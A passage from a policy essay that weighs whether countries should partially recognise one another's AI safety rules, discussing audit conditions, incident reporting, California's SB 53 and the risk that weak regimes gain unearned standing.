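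An audit condition should therefore define the auditor's remit before anything goes wrong. Country A could require the auditor to cover every loss of control, including those in tests, and to send Country A the full findings. It could also approve the auditor or choose one. Responsible Care's certification scheme shows the risk of auditing only management systems, so the auditor should also check what the company did when a test went badly.

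This is the most demanding of the three designs. A developer may reasonably refuse to let a foreign government's chosen auditor see how it trains its best model, and the developer's home government may also refuse. Country A might get further by accepting an auditor whom both governments trust and who would see confidential details on the developer's premises. Nobody prominent appears to have published a detailed plan for recognising AI pledges on the basis of audits, or for a fixed term, so the practical difficulties remain largely unexplored.

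### The case for partial recognition

One benefit is less duplicated work. A single incident at a large developer can now interest the European Commission, several American states and the federal government. After the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had told it to preserve documents. A common incident report could spare engineers from describing the same event in several formats while they are still containing it.

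Partial recognition of reporting rules would save developers a limited amount. It would not stop an attorney general from investigating, and filling in a second form costs very little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The authorities may gain more. The AI Office's small evaluation team could spend its time on new questions if it could rely on a British test, and a country with no evaluators could obtain evidence it would otherwise lack.

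Partial recognition could also give governments a reason to start replacing pledges with laws. Under an all-or-nothing test, a country that relies on pledges gains no recognition by passing a modest law. If each duty counted separately, a short act on incident reporting would earn recognition for that duty at once, and the government could add independent testing later. Ministers could more easily defend each step at home if exporters could see the benefit.

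This works only if countries withhold the larger benefits. Suppose Country A gave Larch full access to its market in return for an enforceable promise to report incidents. Larch would have little reason to support a broader law in Country B. If Country A only excused Larch from filing duplicate reports, Larch would still have to meet Country A's other duties, so it could still gain from fuller recognition.

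### The case against it

The main objection to partial recognition is that weak regimes would gain standing they had not earned. A decision on incident reports may have ten pages of conditions, but a minister or company can simply call it international recognition. Customers who hear this may assume that somebody has judged the models safe.

In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a low floor, which he described as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A foreign authority that accepted a developer's duty to follow such a plan as comparable regulation would be endorsing whatever the developer had written.

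The other fear is that pressure to legislate would fall. A government can answer critics who want a stronger law by pointing to a foreign certificate, or even to an existing domestic law. When Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about the gaps the Hugging Face attack had exposed, a spokesperson replied that the inquiry ignored the governor's signing of SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident.

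Events in California also count against this fear. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself asked for a tougher law after the attack, and the state's experts went on to recommend compulsory standards and shutdown powers. The modest law already in place did not prevent this. It may even have helped, because officials had to say publicly that the attack was not reportable, and that showed which definition needed to change.

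A foreign authority could produce the same effect deliberately by publishing, alongside any duty it recognised, a list of those it had refused to recognise and why. Country B could then truthfully say that Country A accepted its incident reports, but anyone who checked would find that Country A had rejected Larch's right to set its own limit on risk.
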